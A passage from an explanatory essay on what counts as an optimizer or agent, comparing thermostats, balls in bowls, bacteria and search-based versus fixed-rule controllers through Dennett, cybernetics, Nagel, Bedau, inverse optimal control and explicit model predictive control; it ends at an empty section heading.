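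Researchers who want to make Dennett's idea mathematical mostly keep the thermostat. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that people studying agency shouldn't ignore such simple systems, even if the sceptics are right that thermostats only behave as if they were agents. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks when the intentional stance improves predictions beyond those from the physical stance. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant.)

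### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. After watching the system, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

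M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assigned to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average over many specific descriptions. A family of descriptions that allows for almost any behaviour spreads its probability thinly, so it assigns only a low probability to the behaviour that occurred.

Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on what is directly in front of it and its last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, so a device needs a rule for each of 24 situations. This allows about 10¹⁴ different devices, even without random errors. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons by the shortest route, but sometimes makes a wrong move.

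The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

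The third result shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon was hard enough to reach that getting there at all outweighed the wasted steps. The fourth shows a limitation of the method, which assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have predicted the random path slightly better than either family did. The odds of 12 to 1 only mean that the device family explained the path better than the agent family did.

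On another path, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned back to a different one. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. The path was the same both times, so the result depended on which goals the observer considered.

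They place the thermostat on the "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". They treat the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, differently. This network is a fixed mapping from board positions to moves, and it can play at a high level even without the tree search that AlphaGo normally uses. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. On the predictive view, this is a strong reason to call the network an agent, although it may not qualify as an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues, who require an internal search.

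How strongly an observer can favor describing a system as an agent rather than a device depends on how the observer counts complexity. One option is to halve a description's starting probability for each extra bit of length. But any agent can be rewritten as a device that contains a planning program and a goal. This device description is longer only by the length of the planner, so the agent description's advantage is limited, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing devices for computing time. If agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, everything could look like an agent, so they suggest penalizing agents twice for the length of their goals. This adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a prior opinion about which things shouldn't look like agents.

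In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as goal-directed or not. Their measure is based on how well one can predict a variable by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function (another name for an objective function). The method can also be used with a whole class of possible utility functions when the right one is unknown.

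### Which feedback rules are optimal for something

If every feedback rule were optimal for some reasonable objective, it would mean little to call a thermostat optimal. Control theorists can test whether this is true. Usually an engineer chooses an objective and derives the rule that minimizes it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started with the optimal rule and looked for the objective. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control and a quadratic objective.

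The simplest case has one variable x, the distance from a target, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control. If a is positive, x grows when left alone, and if a is negative, it shrinks. The feedback rule is u = −kx, where k is the gain. Suppose the cost is the total over time of

qx² + ru²

where q ≥ 0 is the weight on squared error and r > 0 is the weight on squared effort.

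Doubling the starting error doubles x and u at every later time, so it quadruples the total cost. The lowest possible cost from x is therefore px² for some number p. Under the best control, the cost paid at each moment exactly equals the fall in the remaining cost, so

qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u) = 0

The best u is the one that makes the left side as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2ru + 2px = 0, or u = −(p/r)x. The gain is therefore k = p/r. Substituting u = −kx and p = rk into the equation and dividing by x² gives

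q + rk² + 2rk(a − k) = 0

and so

q/r = k² − 2ak

Now let a = 1, so that x grows unless the control stops it. Any gain above 1 makes x return to zero. A gain of 3 gives q/r = 9 − 6 = 3, so it is optimal when the cost function weights squared error three times as heavily as squared effort. A gain of 1.5 gives q/r = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, which would mean rewarding error, so this rule is stable but isn't optimal for any cost function of this form.

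The totals for a start at x = 1 show why:

| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The weak gain of 1.5 corrects the error so slowly that it takes more total effort than a gain of 2. A gain of 2 also leaves less error, so nobody who cared only about error and effort would choose 1.5.

Kalman's general result uses the *return difference*, which measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in a system's components. A stable rule is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the size of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. In the example, the size at frequency zero is (k − a)/a, which is 2 for a gain of 3 but 0.5 for a gain of 1.5.

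For the proportional thermostat, let x be the room's distance from its resting temperature and u the difference between the actual heating and the heating that holds the room there. The leak gives a = −0.1 and the gain is k = 0.9, so

q/r = 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99

The thermostat is optimal if squared error and squared effort have almost equal weights. But this doesn't distinguish it from other thermostats. When a is negative, every positive gain gives a positive q/r, so any proportional thermostat that heats more when the room is colder is optimal for some positive weights. One that slightly reduced the heating as the room got colder would not be optimal for any positive weights, even if the leak still brought the room to a resting temperature.

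The target in this calculation is also the resting temperature, which changes with the weather. A more natural cost function would be q(T − 20)² + ru², where the target is fixed at 20 and u is the actual heating. When it is 0 outside, holding the room at T takes heating of 0.1T, and the best temperature to hold is 18 only if q/r = 0.09. But the optimal gain for that ratio is about 0.22, well below the thermostat's 0.9. Explaining how fast the room returns to its resting temperature therefore requires a different ratio from explaining the resting temperature itself, so no single cost function of this kind explains both.

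A feedback rule can qualify as optimal much more easily when more kinds of cost function are allowed. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves that every stabilizing linear feedback rule is optimal for infinitely many quadratic cost functions if those functions may include a term that multiplies x by u. One way to construct them starts from (u + kx)², which is zero exactly when the controller follows its rule. This is the same trick as saying that the thermostat minimizes the difference between its output and its own formula.

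Some of these costs are perfectly sensible, though. For a = 1, the gain of 1.5 minimizes the total of

0.25x² + (x + u)²

Since x + u is dx/dt, this objective penalizes error and rapid change, with no separate penalty for effort. Someone who disliked sudden changes might well choose it. A rule that looked wasteful under one kind of objective is therefore optimal under another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which kind to allow.

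### Whether every behaviour maximizes something

The complaint that every behaviour maximizes something is a version of the earlier puzzle about treating a system's exact trajectory as its target. A utility function could assign 1 to the exact record of a room's temperature last Tuesday and 0 to every other record. The room would then have maximized that function, whether or not it had a heater. *Defining optimization* compares this puzzle with the argument that any sequence of choices fits some utility function. Dovetail doesn't think the puzzle seriously threatens attempts to define optimization, but expects a good definition to clear it up.

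Yudkowsky's requirement of a shorter description excludes last Tuesday's record as a target, because stating that target takes as long as stating what happened. Dennett would add that the target doesn't help predict what happens on Wednesday. Kalman's result shows that limiting the allowed objectives also helps. The rule with a gain of 1.5 doesn't minimize any weighted sum of squared error and squared effort, so it is informative to learn that another rule does.

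Biologists have had a similar argument about whether organisms are optimal. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to treating every feature of an organism as an adaptation, since some are by-products of other changes. Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, propose inferring objectives from data and then testing them on data not used for the inference. They also describe work by Klipp and co-workers, who assumed that cells minimize the time a simple chain of chemical reactions takes to convert one substance into another, and predicted when the cells would produce each enzyme. Experiments later confirmed the predictions.

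The heated room allows the same kind of test. For the proportional thermostat, a target of 18 degrees fits freezing days but fails in milder weather. A target a tenth of the way from 20 degrees to the outdoor temperature fits both kinds of day, but it predicts 18 degrees with the window open, when the room is at 16.4. For the thermostat with the integral term, a target of 20 degrees passes all these tests. So the predictive view can give a substantive reason for saying that this thermostat aims at 20 degrees, without claiming that it searches.

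A system that passes such tests may still fit other descriptions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) says there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people stop debating whether the AI systems they build will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes, given the available information, to consider a particular system an agent.

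Having several good descriptions of a system is harmless as long as they make the same predictions, but their predictions may differ in new conditions. Zanon and Bemporad want cost functions that reproduce an existing rule so that they can use them in a controller that solves an optimization problem at each step. The controller must also respect limits, such as a maximum heater output. Every matching cost function gives the same behaviour as the rule away from these limits, but at a limit, different cost functions can make the controller depart from the rule in different ways.

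The maze agent trained on red doors raises the same problem. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggested requiring an intentional description to also work in unfamiliar conditions, but acknowledged that finding one would take further assumptions about how the system works inside. Hubinger and colleagues wanted their definition to capture those internal workings.

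## What separates a thermostat from a ball rolling into a valley

The same equation can describe a room returning to the temperature set on a thermostat and a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl. Anyone who calls the thermostat an optimizer because the room keeps returning to one temperature therefore has to decide whether the ball is an optimizer too.

### One equation for the room and the ball

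Let e be the difference between the room's temperature and its resting temperature. With the proportional thermostat, and time in hours,

de/dt = −e

Now put a small ball in a bowl of thick syrup, and let x be its distance from the lowest point. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the ball back with a force of kx, where k depends on how steeply the bowl curves, and the syrup resists with a force of c times the ball's speed. If the syrup is thick enough that the ball's inertia hardly matters, these forces balance:

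c dx/dt = −kx

With a bowl and a syrup for which k and c are equal, this becomes dx/dt = −x. A ball pushed 6 centimetres from the bottom is 2.2 centimetres away after an hour and 0.3 after three. The room that cooled to 6 degrees below its resting temperature was also 2.2 degrees below it after an hour and 0.3 after three.

The thermostat and the ball also respond alike to lasting disturbances. A steady sideways push F moves the ball's resting place by F/k, where k measures the bowl's steepness, so a bowl ten times as steep cuts the shift to a tenth. The unheated room behaves like a shallow bowl, and the heater's rule makes the bowl ten times as steep, so a lasting change in the weather shifts the room's temperature a tenth as much as it would without the heater.

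The integral term looks harder to imitate, because it brings the room back to 20 degrees in any constant weather. If e now stands for the distance from 20, differentiating the room's equation gives

d²e/dt² + de/dt + 0.2e = 0.1 dT_out/dt

This is the equation of a ball with some inertia. The weather appears in it only as a rate of change, so a change in the weather corresponds to someone sliding the syrup sideways. The moving syrup drags the ball along, and once the syrup stops, the ball returns to the bottom. A passive object can therefore behave like even the better thermostat.

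A definition based only on how the variable changes over time must treat the room with a thermostat and the ball alike. Flint accepts this and counts both as optimizing systems. A definition that includes the thermostat but excludes the ball has to use some other criterion, such as the parts of the system, where its energy comes from, or what happens when someone alters it.

### Purpose as negative feedback

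Philosophers argued about this problem long before anyone discussed mesa-optimizers. Much of that argument began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), whose title refers to the study of goals and purposes. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between how things are and a goal.

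Rosenblueth and colleagues first divide behaviour into *active*, where the object itself supplies the energy, and *passive*, where the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. They then call active behaviour *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed to any final condition. Neither is a gun's, since someone can fire it at random. The behaviour of a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful.

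They then identify teleological behaviour with *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does. This feedback can fail when a machine chasing a light overshoots, as it may then swing back too far, and further still after that. They compare this with patients who have a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

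The essay isn't quite consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback, but it also has a category of purposeful behaviour without it. A snake's strike at a frog is in this category because it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way.

Requiring negative feedback doesn't exclude the ball, because its distance from the bottom also controls the force on it. The requirement that behaviour be active has to exclude it. Ashby discusses a similar case in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If feedback exists whenever two parts affect each other, an ordinary pendulum has feedback between its position and its momentum. In his account, engineers find this "somewhat mystical" and want to see a physical connection that carries the effect back, while mathematicians reply that a theory that depends on finding a wire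 or a nerve would fill up with irrelevant details. Ashby thought the exact definition didn't matter, because the concept stops being useful in complex systems. Even four parts that all affect one another form twenty different loops.

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The essay defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a motionless object would then "behave" whenever things move around it. He also used the pendulum as a counterexample, since it returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. In a rejoinder the same year, he proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about, which excludes both the ball and the thermostat.

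In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's criticism. They seem to have accepted that simple systems can be goal-directed. According to Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), they cite a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. They also refused to define a machine's goal by what its designer wanted, because a weapon might persistently pursue targets that nobody had intended.

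### Missing goals and multiple goals

In his rejoinder, Taylor raised another difficulty, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed in 1959. According to the 1943 essay, "signals from the goal" guide purposeful behaviour. But some goals don't exist, so they can't send signals. Scheffler later used the example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog is trying to get out even if the door never opens.

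The phrase suits a torpedo that follows the noise of a ship, but it misdescribes a thermostat. The thermostat's signal comes from the room's actual temperature, not from the 20-degree target, and the device compares that signal with a setting. If the heater is too weak and the room stays at 15, the feedback continues even though the room never reaches the target. Tugby describes a similar proposal by Frederick Adams, who takes the position of the dial to represent the thermostat's goal. Tugby doubts that such a simple device can represent anything except metaphorically. One can avoid that dispute by saying only that the setting determines where the room would settle if the heater were strong enough.

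That answer relies on what *would* happen. The same approach could be used for the dog, which would leave if the door opened. But suppose the door opens onto a deep freeze, and the dog feels the cold and stays. Its goal had still been to get out. Adding "provided its goal doesn't change" would make the definition of a goal circular. The approach also fails to exclude the ball, since a ball in someone's hand would roll to the bottom if the person let go.

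Scheffler's cases of multiple goals concern behaviour that fits several targets at once. Tugby asks what his baby son wanted on nights when he cried and nobody woke up. He might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone doesn't show which. Similarly, in ordinary weather the thermostat with the integral term keeps the air around its thermometer at 20 degrees, keeps the whole room near 20 and supplies as much heat as the room loses. It can't do all three when something warms only the air near the thermometer, like the fire in Pearson's example.

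*Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* (Wimsatt, 1970) argues that neither side had examined the central concept of feedback. The critics had mostly attacked the use of the word "teleological" and the decision to ignore what was inside the object, while accepting feedback itself on intuition.

### Nagel's independence condition

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour in a way that excludes the ball. He began with two features. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. His main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. If the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

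Nagel knew that a pendulum and a ball in a bowl are also plastic and persistent. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* describes how he used such similarities to argue against treating teleology as special to biology. One can correctly state classical mechanics in terms of goals, and its results about stability resemble biologists' arguments about survival. But he conceded that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous.

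He therefore required the variables that govern the behaviour to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be able to occur with any value of the others at the same moment, except where the goal-directed arrangement itself links them.

A pendulum fails this test because the angle of its bob determines the force that pulls it back. When a one-kilogram bob hangs 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons. At 20 degrees the force is about 3.4 newtons, and under the laws of mechanics it can't be 1.7.

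A thermostat passes this test. When the room is at 12 degrees, the proportional rule makes the heater supply 7.2 degrees per hour. If someone disconnects the thermometer, the heater can supply 7.2 degrees per hour, 2 degrees per hour or no heat at the same room temperature. Nagel made the same point about the Watt governor, which controls a steam engine's speed with a pair of spinning arms. Once someone detaches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

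The human body also seems to pass this test. It holds its temperature near 37 degrees Celsius by sweating, shivering and changing blood flow to the skin. No law of physics ties shivering to one temperature. A person with a fever may shiver at 38 degrees, when they would normally sweat at that temperature.

Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that no version of the condition works, using pendulums as counterexamples. If the condition only requires two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the local temperature changes its length independently of gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob passes when a magnet is placed under it. Requiring the two forces to coordinate excludes the magnet case, but it also excludes the blood example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and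 not to each other.

The disturbing and restoring forces also can't simply be independent, because in a working regulator the restoring force balances the disturbing one. Nagel therefore made an exception for balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that a bowl also brings about its own balance, since the ball no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl, just as the engine no longer holds its speed without the governor.

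Bedau's reply works against Nagel's wording, but the two cases still differ. Detaching the governor removes only a connection. The engine still runs, the arms still swing, and a person can still open and close the steam valve by moving the arms by hand. Shattering the bowl, however, removes the thing that pushed the ball back. A better condition would require that one can break the connection while the parts on both sides of it keep working.

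Bedau concludes that a system has a goal only if its behavior has value. A ball in a bowl has no goal, but the same ball and bowl could serve as a creature's organ of balance or as an instrument for checking whether a surface is steady. The ball would move in the same way, but its motion would now benefit someone. He allows that the system may not have to be useful in fact, as long as someone believed or intended that it would be.

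How a thing came about may explain its purpose, but it is a poor test of whether the thing optimizes. The test would count a manufactured thermostat as an optimizer but not an identical one that formed by chance on an empty planet, although both would hold a room's temperature equally well. It would also count a bowl that someone made to collect marbles.

### Four ways to draw the line

| What separates them | Admits | Excludes | Requires explicit search? |
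|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor one can disconnect | Thermostat, Watt governor, homing torpedo | Ball, pendulum, search program that never measures the room | No |
| An independent energy source | Thermostat with its heater, wind-up clock, candle flame | Ball, soaring bird | No |
| A movable target | Thermostat with a dial | Thermostat with a fixed setting | No |
| Success against new obstacles | Frog under a jar | Ball, rising bubble, most thermostats | No, but it requires some way to change course |

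Looking for a sensor is useful because a sensor can be fooled. Warming a thermostat's thermometer by hand shuts off the heater even in a cold room. The ball can't be fooled this way, because the force on it depends directly on its position. Ashby's general procedure for finding connections between parts is to hold everything else fixed, change one part, and see whether the other behaves differently. This requires intervening in the system, but not knowing what it is made of.

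Some devices that behave just like thermostats have no separate sensor. Certain heating cables contain a material that conducts less electricity as it warms up, so they heat strongly when cold and weakly when hot. The same material responds to the temperature and limits the heat, so there is no sensor to disconnect. Ashby's mathematicians would object that this is an odd basis for deciding whether something optimizes. The requirement also excludes the program that scored six heater settings, because it read only the outdoor temperature. Anyone who considers internal search sufficient for optimization must therefore reject the requirement.

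A heater controlled by a thermostat differs physically from a rolling ball in its energy supply. The ball gives up the energy that someone stored by lifting it, and then it stops. The heater keeps the room 18 degrees warmer than the outdoors for as long as the fuel lasts. But this difference depends on what counts as part of the system. The thermostat itself only switches a furnace that draws on energy from elsewhere, so by the 1943 definitions its behaviour is passive, like the flight of a soaring bird. If the system includes the furnace and fuel, its behaviour is active.

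Having an energy source is also too broad a test. A candle flame passes it because it burns its own fuel, and the flame also stays far hotter than the air and recovers its shape after a draught. Looking back on the early work in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch thought that energy was irrelevant because feedback loops carry information.

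One possible distinction is that a thermostat's target can be changed, a property Flint calls retargetability. This separates the heated room from the ball only by degree, since tilting the valley also moves the lowest point, where the ball settles. Under this criterion, whether a thermostat counts as an optimizer also depends on whether it has a dial, although the dial doesn't affect how the thermostat holds any one temperature.

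The idea of testing a system with new obstacles is older than cybernetics. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, the filings and Romeo both take the straight path. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings stay pressed against it and never go around the edge, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet.

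James also compares air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. If someone inverts a jar full of water over them, the bubbles rise and stay trapped at the top of the jar. The frog also swims up, but then it explores, goes back down and escapes under the rim. He took this pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as his mark of a mind.

Thermostats mostly fail the test. The thermostat in the heated room kept it warm with a window open because the window only increased heat loss, which the thermostat's rule already compensates for. If someone shuts the radiator's valve, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat and has no other way to warm the room. Using this test to define optimization would therefore exclude both the ball and the thermostat.

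A system can overcome obstacles without searching. Romeo may have compared routes in his head, but a frog could escape by following the rule "if something blocks the way up, swim down and sideways for a while". James reports that the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres and found that they often still escaped from under the glass. Random motion can work too. If someone shakes the bowl, the ball may jump a small ridge that would otherwise have stopped it, even though nothing compared two paths.

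### The bacterium and the bubble

The distinction is harder to draw between a bacterium and a bubble in boiling water than between a thermostat and a ball. The bacterium wanders but gradually moves towards more sugar, growing and dividing on the way. The bubble also wanders as it gradually rises, and it may grow and divide too. One participant in an online discussion of optimization asked what the internal difference was, if only the bacterium optimizes.

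Another participant replied that some bacteria try out directions and evaluate them, while the bubble only reacts to the forces on it. The standard example is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles briefly and sets off in a new random direction. Its receptors detect chemicals in the water, and a short chemical memory lets it swim longer before tumbling again if conditions have improved over the last few seconds.

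The bacterium gets closer to the sugar because its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. Suppose it can swim only directly towards the sugar or directly away, at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble picks one of the two directions at random. If runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away, the bacterium moves 30 micrometres forward for every 20 back, which is an average gain of 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds.

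Whether this is explicit search depends on how one reads "candidates". Like Ashby's homeostat, the bacterium tries one option at a time and abandons those that do badly. But the homeostat keeps the first setting that works, while the bacterium eventually tumbles even when things are going well. It compares the present and recent concentrations of a chemical, not two directions, and after a tumble it has no record of the direction it gave up. All of this can be described by a fixed feedback rule with a small memory, under which the bacterium tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. The reply is right that the bacterium tries out directions, but calling this a basic deliberation makes it sound more like a comparison of directions than it is.

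The bacterium and the bubble differ clearly even if neither searches. The bacterium has a sensor, and if its receptors don't work, it still swims and tumbles but no longer drifts towards sugar. The bubble has no comparable part that could fail. The pressure of the surrounding water pushes it up, while the bacterium powers its own swimming. Under James's jar, the bubble would stay at the top, but the bacterium's tumbles would at least keep turning it away from the glass.

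A third participant thought the bacterium doesn't optimize either. On this view, evolution optimized the bacterium, and animals became optimizers when they began to plan using internal representations of the world. When asked about sea cucumbers and plants, the participant proposed testing whether a change in rewards can make the organism change its strategy in a way that lasts after the reward is gone. This is a test for learning, so a chess program with fixed code might fail it even while searching through millions of positions.

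### Counting the ball as an optimizer

Dovetail, by contrast, counts the ball as an optimizer. Its *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most proposed definitions would include any system heading for an attractor, and that very simple systems of this kind are poor examples, because people care about optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail's researchers still tend to regard attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and look to agents for the more interesting class.

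Some philosophers hold a similar view of goals. Nagel allowed that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of change a system can compensate for. Tugby asks why we shouldn't then accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, only less so than a homing missile.

Ranking systems by the size of the disturbances they can recover from may place the ball above the thermostat. A ball in a wide valley can return to the bottom after being pushed a hundred metres, while a thermostat with a weak heater may fail to warm a room back up on a cold night. To rank the thermostat higher, we have to count the kinds of disturbance each system can handle instead of measuring their size, and then we have to decide when two disturbances differ in kind.

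Bedau objects that the attractor view would assign the wrong goal to a broken system. Suppose the heater jams on, adding heat at 3.5 degrees per hour, when it is 0 degrees outside. The room settles at 35 degrees and returns there after any disturbance. On the attractor view, the system now optimizes for 35, although most people would say the thermostat is failing to keep the room at 20.

This objection is stronger against a theory of purpose than against a theory of optimization. Dovetail could answer that the jammed system does tend towards 35, and that 20 is what the owner wants. Nagel's worry that the concept would become superfluous is also weaker here. A physicist can still find it useful to say that every object has a mass, because the amounts differ. But the comparison with mass works only if people agree on how to measure how much a system optimizes. Dovetail is still looking for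 practical ways to identify optimizing systems, and thinks these may also let people calculate how strongly a system optimizes.

Counting the ball as an optimizer also shifts the original disagreement to the question of which optimizers are agents. Dovetail still has to answer that question, and a thermostat with a sensor, a heater and a dial is as awkward a case for a definition of agents as it was for the definition of optimizers.

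## Whether a fixed rule can do the work of a search

A fixed rule and a search can give the same answers. Let x be how far some quantity is from its target. At each step a controller chooses a correction u between −1 and 1, and the distance becomes

x′ = x + u

The controller should minimize (x + u)² + u², which penalizes both the remaining error and the effort of correcting it.

One way to do this is to try out corrections. When x is 1, corrections of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 cost 1, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5, so a program that compares these five picks −0.5. Another way is to do the calculus beforehand. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2(x + u) + 2u = 0, or u = −x/2. When x is above 2 or below −2, this formula asks for a larger correction than the controller can make. The cost rises steadily on either side of its minimum, so the best choice is then the nearer limit. The result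 is a rule with three pieces:

| x | Correction u |
|---|---|
| Below −2 | 1 |
| From −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| Above 2 | −1 |

If the program's candidates are 0.01 apart, its corrections never differ from the rule's by more than 0.005, and a longer list would bring them closer still. Someone who could see only x and u would have no practical way to tell the two controllers apart. Yet the rule only checks which range x is in and does at most one division, without scoring any corrections. Under a definition that requires internal search, only the program is therefore an optimizer, though both controllers do the same job equally well.

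### Solving every case in advance

Many controllers have to plan several steps ahead. *Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, within limits such as a heater's maximum output. It carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) gives an algorithm that does all of this planning before the controller runs. It assumes a linear system, a quadratic cost, and limits on the states and actions. The best action is then a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state, like the three-piece rule, so the running controller only has to find which piece applies and evaluate it. According to *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000), this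 version, which engineers call *explicit MPC*, keeps all the stability and performance properties of the original.

The pieces come from the limits. A limit is *active* when the best plan reaches it. Once we know which limits are active, the rest of the problem reduces to linear equations, whose solution is a single linear formula. Each combination of active limits can therefore produce one piece.

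The number of pieces grows when the example plans two corrections instead of one. Suppose the objective is to minimize the sum of both squared errors and both squared corrections. Each correction can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which makes nine combinations, but only five occur. The table shows three, and the other two are mirror images for negative x.

| x | First correction | Second correction |
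|---|---|---|
| From −5/3 to 5/3 | −3x/5 | −x/5 |
| From 5/3 to 3 | −1 | −(x − 1)/2 |
| Above 3 | −1 | −1 |

With ten corrections there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and with two controls at each of ten steps there are about 3.5 billion. Many never occur, but the number that do can still be very large. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) states that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the number of steps. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) gives an example with vehicles connected by springs and dampers, in which the count "explode[s] quickly" with ten or more steps or more than three vehicles. Its own method splits the problem into small parts and needs only 432 pieces, which take up 287 kilobytes, but the controller has to do several rounds of calculation at each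 step to fit the parts together. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) concludes that ordinary explicit MPC is practical only for small problems over short horizons.

A fixed rule can therefore replace this kind of search exactly, but it may be too big to store. The 2023 paper suggests learning an approximation of the rule from examples of what the full controller does.

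### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge named the two approaches in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (2022). *Direct optimization* works out an answer for each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches before each move. *Amortised optimization* learns a mapping from situations to answers, using a collection of solved problems. It is called amortised because a large initial computation is spread over many later uses.

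In simplified notation, a direct optimizer faced with a situation s finds

a* = the action a that minimizes L(a, s)

where L is the cost of taking action a in s. An amortised optimizer has a function f with adjustable parameters φ. Training chooses the φ that minimizes the average difference between f(s; φ) and the known answer a* over the whole collection. After that, the system only calculates f(s; φ). The three-piece rule is a special case in which the mapping is exact and came from algebra rather than from examples.

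Millidge argues that the two approaches improve differently with more computing power. A chess program that searches needs only the rules of the game and can, in principle, play arbitrarily well if it has enough time. An amortised player needs to see millions of games, and more computing power mainly helps it match those examples more closely. If no example contains a good answer to a problem, matching the examples better won't provide one. A reader objected that a system that learns by trial and error can use extra computing power to generate new examples, which may include answers its earlier behaviour never reached. The objection seems right, so the contrast holds best when the set of examples is fixed.

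Many systems combine fixed rules with search. AlphaGo, for instance, uses learned estimates of good moves and winning chances to guide its tree search. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

### When the goal or the dynamics change

Suppose the weight on effort triples in the one-step example, so that the cost is (x + u)² + 3u². The best correction is now −x/4. A search program needs only the new weight in its cost function to find this correction, but the stored rule still gives −x/2. At x = 2, the rule's correction of −1 has a cost of 4, while the best correction, −0.5, has a cost of 3.

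A change in the dynamics can do more damage. If someone reverses the connection, so that x′ = x − u, the stored rule pushes x from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and further away at every step. A search program with the corrected equation would choose 0.5 and halve the error. With the old equation, it would choose −0.5 and fail exactly as the rule does, much as the heating program failed with the window open. The advantage of a search program is that its goal and model are separate, so someone can correct one without working out every answer again.

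A rule can cover some changes if its designers anticipate them. If r is the penalty on effort, the formula u = −x/(1 + r) works for every positive r, within the same limits. But the rule now needs r as an input, and in larger problems each added input makes the table bigger or requires more training examples.

The search that a stored rule avoids has usually happened earlier. In explicit MPC, an algorithm works through the combinations of limits before the controller runs. So a fixed rule's success doesn't show that no search was needed to find it.

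### Chess without a search tree

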